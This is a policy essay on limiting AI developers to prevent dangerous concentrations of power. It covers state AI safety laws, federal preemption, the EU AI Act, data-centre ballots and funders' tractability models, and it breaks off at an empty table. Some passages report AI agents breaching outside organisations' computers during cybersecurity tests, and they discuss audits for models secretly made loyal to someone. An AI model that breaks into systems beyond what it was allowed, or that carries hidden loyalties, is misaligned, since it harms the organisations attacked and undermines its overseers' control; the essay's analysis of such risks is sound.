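Audits for hidden aims also avoid the trade-off, because they can catch both AI systems that have gone wrong by accident and those that someone has secretly made loyal to themselves. The case for a monopoly would be stronger if AI began to produce cheap weapons without matching defences, or if companies repeatedly cut safety tests to keep up with rivals. If defences kept pace, we would have much less reason to accept the risk of a monopoly.

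A few people think that even a single ruler might treat everyone well, because AI would make that cheap. If the world's output grew a hundredfold, giving 8 billion people $100,000 a year each would take about 7 per cent of it. But today's rich could already do far more for the poor than they do, and someone willing to seize power is unlikely to be unusually kind. The Khmer Rouge, whose power in Cambodia was unchecked, killed a quarter of its people in four years.

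### Halting superintelligence

Another critic of the profile, commenting on *New 80k problem profile*, the forum post that introduced it, proposed banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until somebody knows how to make it safe. He complained that 80,000 Hours had left this option off its list. The profile's author replied that less capable AI might be enough to concentrate power dangerously, so a ban might have to cover AGI too and start soon.

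A halt that came early enough would prevent coalition substitution, because rulers and companies would still need human workers, who could strike, resign or refuse. But as training got cheaper, whoever enforced the halt would have to monitor more and more computers, and a government with that much surveillance could abuse it. If only some countries stopped, the others could take the lead. A halt would be more promising if inspectors from several countries could reliably detect large training runs, and less promising if small groups could train the banned models in secret.

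It is also unclear how many voters want a ban. The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) combines two very different policies. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 about competing approaches, and most supported measures to make AI's deployment safe rather than an outright ban or no rules at all. Both organisations want stricter rules for AI, so they had little reason to play down support for limits.

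## What attempts to limit AI developers have achieved

Since 2024, people have tried to limit AI developers through state legislatures, Congress, attorneys general, the European Union, voluntary pledges and local ballots. If a few victories can tip an industry into accepting limits, we would expect each law to make the next one easier to pass and harder to weaken. If slow institutional work succeeds, we would expect reformers to lose at first, come back with proposals they have already drafted, and get part of what they wanted. If the pessimists are right, we would expect companies to defeat or weaken any rule that would stop them from doing something they care about.

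### From a veto to annual audits

American state laws are the best test of attempts to limit AI developers, because legislators in several states have taken up versions of the same idea in turn. The first was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to remain able to turn their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if their models caused harm.

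Fortune (2024) reported that the bill's supporters included groups linked to effective altruism, some of them funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its opponents had far more money. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all were lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign and reportedly hired a lobbyist who knew Governor Gavin Newsom, according to The American Prospect. In mid-August, The Nation (2024) could not identify one major AI company that supported the bill.

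Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which also singles out the largest models, so that can't have been a decisive objection. But the duties had changed a great deal. SB 53 drops the off-switch requirement, and developers must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

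An early version of SB 53 also required an independent audit every year, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). California's legislators dropped that requirement, but Illinois's put a similar one into SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

| Bill | Outcome | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | File safety plans, be able to turn models off, accept liability for some harms |
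| California SB 53 | Signed in 2025 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in 2025 | Similar duties, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in 2026 | Similar duties, report within 72 hours, and pay for an annual audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | Nothing compulsory, but the state sets standards for auditors and registers them |

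Sources disagree about whether New York's law requires an audit. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that it requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Two law firms' comparisons of the statutes, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), find an audit requirement only in Illinois.

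By 2026 the largest developers had changed sides, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. It passed the House unanimously and received only five votes against it in the Senate. TechNet, a trade group, still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards.

The bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported required much less of them than SB 1047 would have, so their support is little evidence of whether they would accept a stronger one. They also had a practical reason to want matching state laws, which would spare them from following different rules in each state. OpenAI told Illinois senators that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction. These motives make it harder to tell whether this was the start of tipping, with former opponents joining once they saw which way things were going.

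Anthropic has since proposed stricter regulation than its own interest in uniform rules would require. In 2024 it wanted government, industry and academics to develop testing gradually. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that regulators treat the most advanced models like aircraft and block the release of any that fail safety tests, a power no American state has given itself.

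The Illinois audits are much weaker. An auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following its own published plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something dangerous. A company can also rewrite the plan, as long as it publishes any important change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest companies that have to pay for an audit have revenue of just over $500 million a year, so they take in $3 million about every two days.

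These laws therefore mostly require disclosure. They make it harder for a developer to hide its actions but leave it free to choose them. The Illinois provisions for employees may matter more than the fines. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an anonymous reporting system in which large developers must send monthly updates to employees who raise a concern. This system protects people who could refuse to go along with an abuse of power, for as long as companies still need them.

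California's latest laws look even weaker, since the system they set up is voluntary. But they address an objection that had helped to stop compulsory audits, which was that hardly any qualified AI auditors existed and nobody had agreed what they should check. Trade groups had made this argument to legislators. According to the trade news site CIO Dive, SB 813, sponsored by a group called Fathom, lets the state recognise organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with rules about their independence. Tech trade associations opposed SB 813 too. FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* shows that the bill was introduced in February 2025 and took 11 months to pass the state Senate, by 31 votes to 7. The two laws will be useful groundwork if California later makes audits compulsory.

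So far, events fit the institutional view best. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, reformers kept the parts that could pass and moved the audit clause to a state that would accept it. The first compulsory audits will start more than three years after the veto. But the pessimists can point out that the bill's strongest duties have not been revived.

### Washington against the states

Congress could undo all this work with a single act that overrides state law, which is called *preemption*. Republicans in Congress, the Trump administration and much of the technology industry have wanted such an act since 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that companies need one set of national rules. It counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

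| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, as part of a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | In effect, but it can't repeal a state law |
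| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules displace conflicting state ones | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding certain duties for developers | Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it |

None of these attempts has produced a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Republicans tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). The next serious proposal, a bipartisan draft in June 2026, shortened the proposed ban on state AI laws to three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, thought even that was too long, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, *Panelists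 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Colorado cut back its AI law without any action by Congress. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both challenged the state's 2024 AI Act in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change, but it does mean that counting laws passed would have overstated what reformers achieved in Colorado. Also in May 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA, a tech trade group, had asked him to veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

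The FRONTIER Act changed direction after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would make the federal law a minimum and keep stricter state laws in force. Three days later the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

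Passing it will still be hard, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and the president can veto any that pass. But the same obstacles protect the state laws. Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy has a large advantage in Washington, so the reformers' most valuable achievement may have been passing state laws before Congress could agree on a ban.

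### Two attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which later controlled a for-profit subsidiary. In December 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control and turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Former employees and a coalition of charities objected, and Musk, a co-founder, was already suing the company.

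Two officials already had the authority to intervene, so the objectors needed neither a new law nor a large movement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, are responsible for making sure that charities in their states use their assets for their stated purpose. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed the restructuring to go ahead on conditions. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the directors must put the nonprofit's mission ahead of shareholders' interests.

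This deal limits what a developer may do, so it is a stronger kind of measure than the state disclosure laws, and it took less than a year. But almost the same people sat on both boards when the deal was made, so at first the nonprofit's directors were largely overseeing themselves. The method also depends on a charity controlling the developer, which is an accident of history. Google, Meta and xAI have no such charity for an attorney general to protect.

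### Fines in Europe, promises in America

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, require a company to withdraw the model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. A hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 200 times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois.

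Other EU rules, covering "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants, were due to start applying on the same day, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay shows that legal duties can be postponed even after a law has passed. The postponed rules apply to many companies besides the frontier developers, so the delay doesn't remove the Commission's new powers over the largest models.

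Voluntary limits have done worse. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news outlet Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing hurts a company more when its rivals are close, so companies are likely to drop such pledges when competition is fiercest. The Illinois act wouldn't prevent this, because it lets a developer weaken its own safety plan if it publishes and explains the change.

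In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The companies could have adopted these measures without the accord, so its effect depends on whether a public promise makes them more likely to follow through.

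### Data centres on the ballot

Local voters have been much less willing to compromise. On 3 November 2026, voters in 41 places across ten states decided on measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need. They chose new restrictions or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings for large industrial projects.

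*Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that residents started more than half of these measures. It traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from an xAI facility. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. That figure comes from one side, but even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, the companies and their allies gained very little from their spending.

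Many of the successful measures were narrower than the construction bans and halts to all planned facilities that Mother Jones describes. Some apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others last only 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, more than three-quarters of voters chose outright bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

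In August, a survey by the news site Heatmap found that 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, so a committed minority didn't have to tip public opinion. Activists gave that majority a way to make a binding decision, as in the legal threshold mechanism. They were most likely to collect signatures where they expected to win, so a record of 40 out of 41 doesn't mean that almost any American town would vote the same way.

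These votes limit where a company can build, but not what it does with its models or who controls them, and a company that loses in one town can try another. The votes could even concentrate power. The National Law Review notes that sites which already have permission and electricity are becoming more valuable because they face less new competition. If building gets harder everywhere, companies that already have plenty of computing capacity will find it easier to stay ahead. That may not matter to residents who voted because of their electricity bills, but it does matter to anyone who hoped the measures would weaken the largest developers.

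### What the election money bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its donors included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The campaign for limits therefore relied on wealth from one of the companies it would limit, an awkward example of Lechterman's worry about donors.

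Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when the report appeared. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. These rates, 85 and 59 per cent, can't be compared directly, because Leading the Future funded many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates the problem with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. If, for illustration, 30 of Leading the Future's wins had been in safe seats, it would have won 11 of its other 18 races, or 61 per cent, close to Public First's rate.

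The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. So a legislator who limits AI companies can lose his career over it, even when his supporters outspend his opponents.

That victory also seriously harmed Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites figures from the Intercept, according to which the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the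 Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

The employees' protest is the clearest case here of staff making a powerful person back down. A company that needs its engineers has to take some notice when they object to where its president's money goes. Staff at AI companies have also written a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but it is not binding on anyone.

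By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to NBC exit polls. The second figure probably overstates how many votes AI decided, because people who are asked about an issue by name often say it matters. HR NEWS noted just before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, call the result a warning to politicians who side with the industry, but also say Republicans faced strong national headwinds. Nobody can tell from one election how much of the Democrats' victory came from AI.

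Campaign spending didn't reliably win politicians' loyalty either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. The group may be better at blocking bills than at choosing who wins elections, since one reluctant committee or 41 senators can be enough to stop a bill. Companies also have lobbyists, who work whether or not there is an election. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, by Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the industry, counts 86 lobbyists for Meta alone and $13.8 million of lobbying in six months.

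### Whether the summer's incidents opened a window

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. If policy windows open after alarming events, these incidents could have opened one.

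But much of the legislation came before the incidents, so they can't have caused it. Pritzker signed the Illinois law five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. SB 813 had passed California's Senate in January, and the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act was public by early June.

Incidents may have helped at later stages. When Newsom signed SB 813, its author, Jerry McNerney, referred to that week's news about the dangers of AI agents (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The White House accord came in late September. Trahan's revised bill would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits of AI systems that help to build new ones (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But she revised it after her party won both houses in an election, and that victory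 could have led to a stronger bill without any incident.

Most likely, there was a political opportunity to limit AI developers, and it helped proposals that people had been drafting for a year or more. So far it has produced a voluntary accord and a voluntary system of audits, but no binding federal limit. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. The new Congress meets in January 2027. If it passes nothing before attention moves on, the industry will have come through its worst summer with only voluntary commitments.

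### Looking for feedback

The laws, votes and donations changed quickly, but calling this a social tipping point also requires evidence that each change caused further changes of the same kind. Three processes here might qualify.

States have copied each other's laws. Illinois modelled its law on those of California and New York, and Illinois legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Each law gives the next state a tested text and companies a reason to prefer matching rules. But Colorado weakened its law, and Fiefia withdrew a similar bill in Utah, though he plans to bring it back. A researcher could test for feedback by checking whether states become more likely to pass such a law as others do, after allowing for the party in power, but the three closely matching laws passed so far are too few to measure this.

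Another possible feedback loop involves fear of the industry's money. White argues that the cryptocurrency committees get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them. If AI money inspired the same fear, some legislators who wanted stricter rules would have kept quiet, as in Kuran's model, and each one who speaks up and keeps their seat would make it safer for others to do the same. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Votes in the next Congress, particularly by members who took the industry's money, will test this better than victory speeches.

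Restrictions on new data centres make existing ones more valuable, which gives their owners a reason to defend the restrictions. This feedback loop has the clearest economic mechanism but is the least encouraging, because it could make the limits last while also protecting powerful companies from competitors.

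## How to estimate the tractability of slow, contested work

A funder who is deciding whether to pay for the next AI law can't wait years to see how it turns out. The three-factor formula needs a figure for tractability, and nobody publishes one for campaigns like this. It is easier to start with the share of the problem that the extra money would solve, and to guess that in pieces:

Expected share solved = (added chance of success × share of the problem solved × chance of arriving in time × expected persistence) − expected backfire

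Dividing the result by the percentage increase in resources gives the tractability.

| Term | Meaning | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of success | Chance of winning with the extra effort, minus the chance without it | Similar campaigns, including failed ones; vote counts; opponents' plans |
| Share of the problem solved | How much of the harm the reform prevents while it is in force | What the rule forbids, whom it exempts, how similar rules worked |
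| Chance of arriving in time | Chance that a successful reform takes effect before it is too late | How long similar reforms took; forecasts of AI progress |
| Expected persistence | Fraction of the period that matters for which the campaign keeps the reform in force | Records of repeal and weakening |
| Expected backfire | Chance of making the problem worse, times how much worse | Abuses of similar powers; objections from critics |

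All the terms in the estimate have to describe the same reform. Fin Moorhouse, in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024), shows the error that can result when they don't. A coin flip decides which of two puzzles goes into a box. One pays $1,000 but gives you a 0.1 per cent chance of solving it in an hour, and the other pays $1 and gives you a 99 per cent chance. Multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance, about 50 per cent, values an hour's work at $250. It is worth about $1, because the big prize comes only with the hard puzzle.

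California's SB 1047 would have done more than SB 53, but it was harder to pass. Multiplying the two bills' average strength by their average chance of passing would overestimate the campaign's expected effect, so it's better to estimate the expected effect of each bill separately.

### When nobody knows what winning costs

Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model in 2014 for problems of unknown difficulty. Solving a problem takes some amount of resources, *D*, and spending less achieves nothing. He mainly had research questions in mind, but thought the model might also cover attempts at systemic change through political lobbying. It suits a bill that either passes or fails, and a society with a tipping point.

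Suppose campaigners have spent $1 million and know how much money winning takes. Doubling their spending to $2 million achieves nothing if winning takes $100 million, but it is enough if winning takes $1.5 million.

Usually nobody knows *D* even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating it as equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale between the lowest plausible cost, *x*, and the highest, *y*. On such a scale, every doubling covers the same distance. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is then ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

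If *D* could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, each doubling of spending within that range adds ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000, or about 10 percentage points, to the chance of success. Returns are therefore logarithmic, and going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much as going from $500 million to $1 billion, at a five-hundredth of the cost.

Early money can therefore still be the most useful, even when there is a tipping point. For a funder who doesn't know where the tipping point is, each dollar raises the chance of success by slightly less than the dollar before, even if the work later looks like years of failure followed by sudden success. The exception is spending below the bottom of the range. In this example, the first $500,000 achieves nothing unless more money follows.

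Moorhouse warns against treating a best guess about *D* as a fact. Suppose campaigners think winning will cost $30 million, others will spend $20 million, and they can add $20 million. If their guess were certain to be right, their money would turn a certain loss into a certain win. With the range above, it raises the chance of winning by only 10 percentage points. A wider range makes the gain smaller. If the range runs from $100,000 to $10 billion, doubling total spending adds 6 points.

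The same mistake can also make people too pessimistic. Someone who is sure that winning costs $100 million sees no value in increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million, even though $2 million might be enough. Moorhouse recommends a "moderate fatalism", in which people accept that they probably won't make the difference but act anyway if the small chance that they will is worth it.

### How far problems can differ

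Funders often support several reforms at once. Suppose six equally valuable reforms cost $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million, $16 million and $32 million. If campaigners start with the cheapest, they need $1 million in total to win one, $3 million to win two, $7 million to win three and $63 million to win all six. Each further win roughly doubles total spending.

Cotton-Barratt argues that many fields will follow this pattern if the costs of solving their problems span several orders of magnitude, costs and benefits aren't closely related, and no single problem matters far more than the rest. The last condition may not hold for extreme concentrations of power, where one enforceable limit on autonomous weapons might be worth more than a dozen disclosure laws.

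Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes mostly from science and industry. He notes, for instance, that American drug approvals have kept a roughly steady pace while the resources spent on drug discovery grew exponentially. He thinks the pattern could extend to lobbying for a range of related policies, but he gives no political data. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of leading researchers rose with the logarithm of a field's size in mature fields but with its square root in new ones. If progress in a new field also follows the square root, doubling the field's resources raises its total output by 41 per cent, so adding resources to a young field may remain worthwhile for longer than the logarithmic rule implies.

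In a 2022 essay listed in the EA Forum's *Tractability*, Thomas Kwa argues that problems differ less in tractability than people think, and that most fall within a hundredfold range. He assumes logarithmic returns, with each doubling of resources solving 10 per cent of a typical problem. Solving 10 per cent of a problem ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that on most solvable problems, even very hard ones. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling would solve all of it, and such opportunities are rare.

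Kwa allows for exceptions, such as problems that are impossible to solve, that nobody has a plan for attacking, or whose returns are far from logarithmic. Covid-19 was an example of the last kind. When it appeared, a second million dollars clearly would not deliver a vaccine to billions of people, but a second $100 billion might.

His range also becomes misleading if people define a problem too broadly. Suppose an advocate replaces "stop AI companies from capturing their regulators" with "make sure nobody ever abuses power". She calls the new problem 1,000 times as important and assumes it is at most 100 times less tractable. Her project now scores at least ten times higher, although the money would pay the same lawyers to do the same work.

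### When neglect is a reason to stay away

Donny Feng says diminishing returns are likely when a project's benefits are modular, additive and independent. Bednets fit this description because each net protects somebody whether or not the next one arrives, but campaigns often don't. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that each new supporter can make a cause more visible and harder to ignore, which brings in others. A campaign may then have *increasing returns*, with each added dollar achieving more than the one before.

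A funder should consider what a project would achieve if fully funded, as well as what the next million dollars would achieve. Suppose a legal project solves 0.1 per cent of a problem for every million dollars, and a national campaign needs $10 million for a 20 per cent chance of solving 10 per cent of it. The campaign's first million achieves nothing on its own, so a funder who compares only the next million will always choose the legal project. But if somebody pays for the whole campaign, it solves an average of 0.2 per cent per million, twice as much as the legal project.

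Moorhouse's earlier essay, *Concave and convex altruism* (2022), recommends this second comparison for projects with increasing returns. The funder estimates the best result a project could reasonably achieve, multiplies it by the chance of achieving it, and divides by the full cost of a serious attempt. Donors who can't afford a serious attempt alone have to coordinate. Some fundraising platforms help by holding pledges and returning them if the total falls short of the target.

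Starting work in an empty field also has disadvantages. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Simcikas describes considering work on baitfish welfare, which seemingly nobody was doing. He first saw the neglect as an advantage, but then realised that somebody would have to build the knowledge from nothing and probably start an organisation staffed entirely by beginners.

Neglect is a reason for a donor to stay away if the cost of a serious attempt is fairly well known and exceeds what the donor can give, and nobody else is likely to make up the difference. It is also a bad sign if capable people tried the same approach and left. But if the cost is unknown and could be low, or an early grant would attract other funders, a neglected field is attractive. For AI-enabled concentration of power, funders have already paid some of the set-up costs since 2024, so neglect is a weaker reason to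 stay away than it was.

### An opponent who spends back

In the threshold model, the cost of winning stays fixed while the campaigners raise money, but a company that opposes them can increase that cost. A simple way to model this is to make each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. If the campaigners' effort is *x* and their opponent's is *y*, the campaigners win with probability *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*).

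Suppose campaigners spend $1 million and their opponent spends $100 million. If the campaigners double their spending, their chance of winning rises from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the opponent then doubles its spending too, their chance falls back to about 1 per cent.

But the opponent would have to spend $100 million to cancel that million. A company that would lose $5 billion if the campaign won gains only about $48 million, on average, by removing the extra percentage point, so it would do better to keep its money. In this model, then, a small campaign can be good value *because* its opponent is already spending so much.

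That conclusion reverses if each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its effort, which gives the larger side a disproportionate advantage. A campaign with $1 million against an opponent with $100 million then wins one time in 10,000, and doubling its budget raises this to four in 10,000. Each added dollar improves the campaign's chances by more than the last until it is more than half the size of its opponent, so a funder should pay for a large campaign or none at all.

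Real contests don't follow either formula closely if *x* and *y* are sums of money. Local campaigners won nearly all the data-centre votes of November 2026, although their own side says they were heavily outspent. In Washington, defending an existing policy is a bigger advantage than having more money. An analyst who uses the model should count voters, allies and existing law as part of each side's effort, although there is no obvious way to add them up.

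Tactics can also lose force as other groups copy them and opponents learn to counter them. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt (2011) recall that flooding Congress with phone calls was effective until everybody did it. Public-interest lawsuits were a powerful new tactic in the 1970s but became less effective as their targets organised and found ways to fight back. A tactic's past success may therefore overstate how well it will work in the next campaign.

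### Racing a deadline

Some reforms are useful only if they arrive before a company or ruler becomes too powerful to limit. Suppose a reform and this point of no return each have a constant yearly chance of happening, with expected waits of ten and five years respectively. The point of no return is then twice as likely to come first, so the reform has a one-in-three chance of arriving in time.

In general, the reform's chance is the expected wait for the deadline divided by the sum of the two waits. It depends heavily on forecasts about AI, which disagree. Longview Philanthropy fears hard-to-reverse steps within five years, while a small majority in the Council on Foreign Relations' survey expected dozens of actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Neither forecast gives a date for a point of no return, but they leave room for very different deadlines:

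| Expected wait for the deadline | Reform expected in 10 years arrives first | Reform expected in 3 years arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 23% | 50% |
| 5 years | 33% | 63% |
| 10 years | 50% | 77% |
| 25 years | 71% | 89% |

A short deadline favours quick reforms, which Longview also favours. With a 25-year deadline, a slow reform is nearly as likely as a quick one to happen in time, and could easily be the better choice if it solves more of the problem.

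Someone who is unsure which forecast to believe should average the chances in the table, not the deadlines. If deadlines of 3 and 25 years seem equally plausible, a ten-year reform has a 47 per cent chance of arriving in time. Using the average deadline of 14 years would give 58 per cent, which is too high.

Assuming a constant yearly chance is a simplification, because a law must be drafted before it can pass. If the ten-year reform can't take effect in the first two years, its chance of beating a five-year deadline falls from 33 to 26 per cent.

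Another easy mistake is to count the deadline twice. Suppose a campaign shortens the expected wait for a reform from 20 years to ten. With a five-year deadline, the chance that the reform arrives in time rises from 20 to 33 per cent, so the campaign adds 13 percentage points. That figure already combines the added chance of success with the chance of arriving in time. Multiplying it by 33 per cent would make the campaign look about a third as effective as it is.

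### What lasts, and what does harm

The referendums Freitas-Groff studied give a starting point for estimating how long a policy win will last. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to ask whether campaigners have a plausible plan for protecting what they win. They contrast America's tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, which created forces that kept the policy in place, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which later politicians undid bit by bit.

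The period that matters may be short. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this century could see certain institutions and distributions of power become effectively permanent. If so, a five-year law that is in force when that happens could be worth more than a fifty-year law that is not. Derek Shiller, commenting on Manheim's essay about the long-term future, adds that better technology may help people design institutions that perpetuate themselves. That would make both good and bad limits last longer.

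*Beyond Existential Risk* also gives an example of a measure that works but does net harm. In it, a strong world government cuts the risk of extinction from terrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control makes the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable. The loss is about five times as large as the gain. An estimate of backfire should therefore include the harm done if campaigners get exactly what they asked for, as well as the chance that somebody abuses the new powers.

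### One campaign, three estimates

Suppose a group wants a law requiring independent testers to check AI models for hidden loyalties before any government agency uses them. The figures here are invented. Specialists already spend $5 million on the wider problem, the campaign would cost another $5 million, and solving the whole problem would be worth 10 million healthy years of life.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
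|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of success | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Share of the problem solved | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Chance of arriving in time | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| Expected persistence | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Benefit in healthy years | 140 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Expected backfire in healthy years | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Net result in healthy years | −1,860 | 1,500 | 31,900 |

The low estimate of the added chance of success comes from the contest with an opponent 100 times as large, and the high estimate comes from the case where the threshold lies somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion. The chances of arriving in time are for a ten-year reform with deadlines of three, five and ten years. The low case includes a 2 per cent chance that the work backfires and makes the whole problem 1 per cent worse.

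The campaign buys a healthy year for about $3,300 in the middle case and $160 in the high one. In the low case it does harm. To find out which input matters most, one can change them one at a time and keep the others at their middle values:

| Input changed | Net result at its low-case value | Net result at its high-case value |
|---|---|---|
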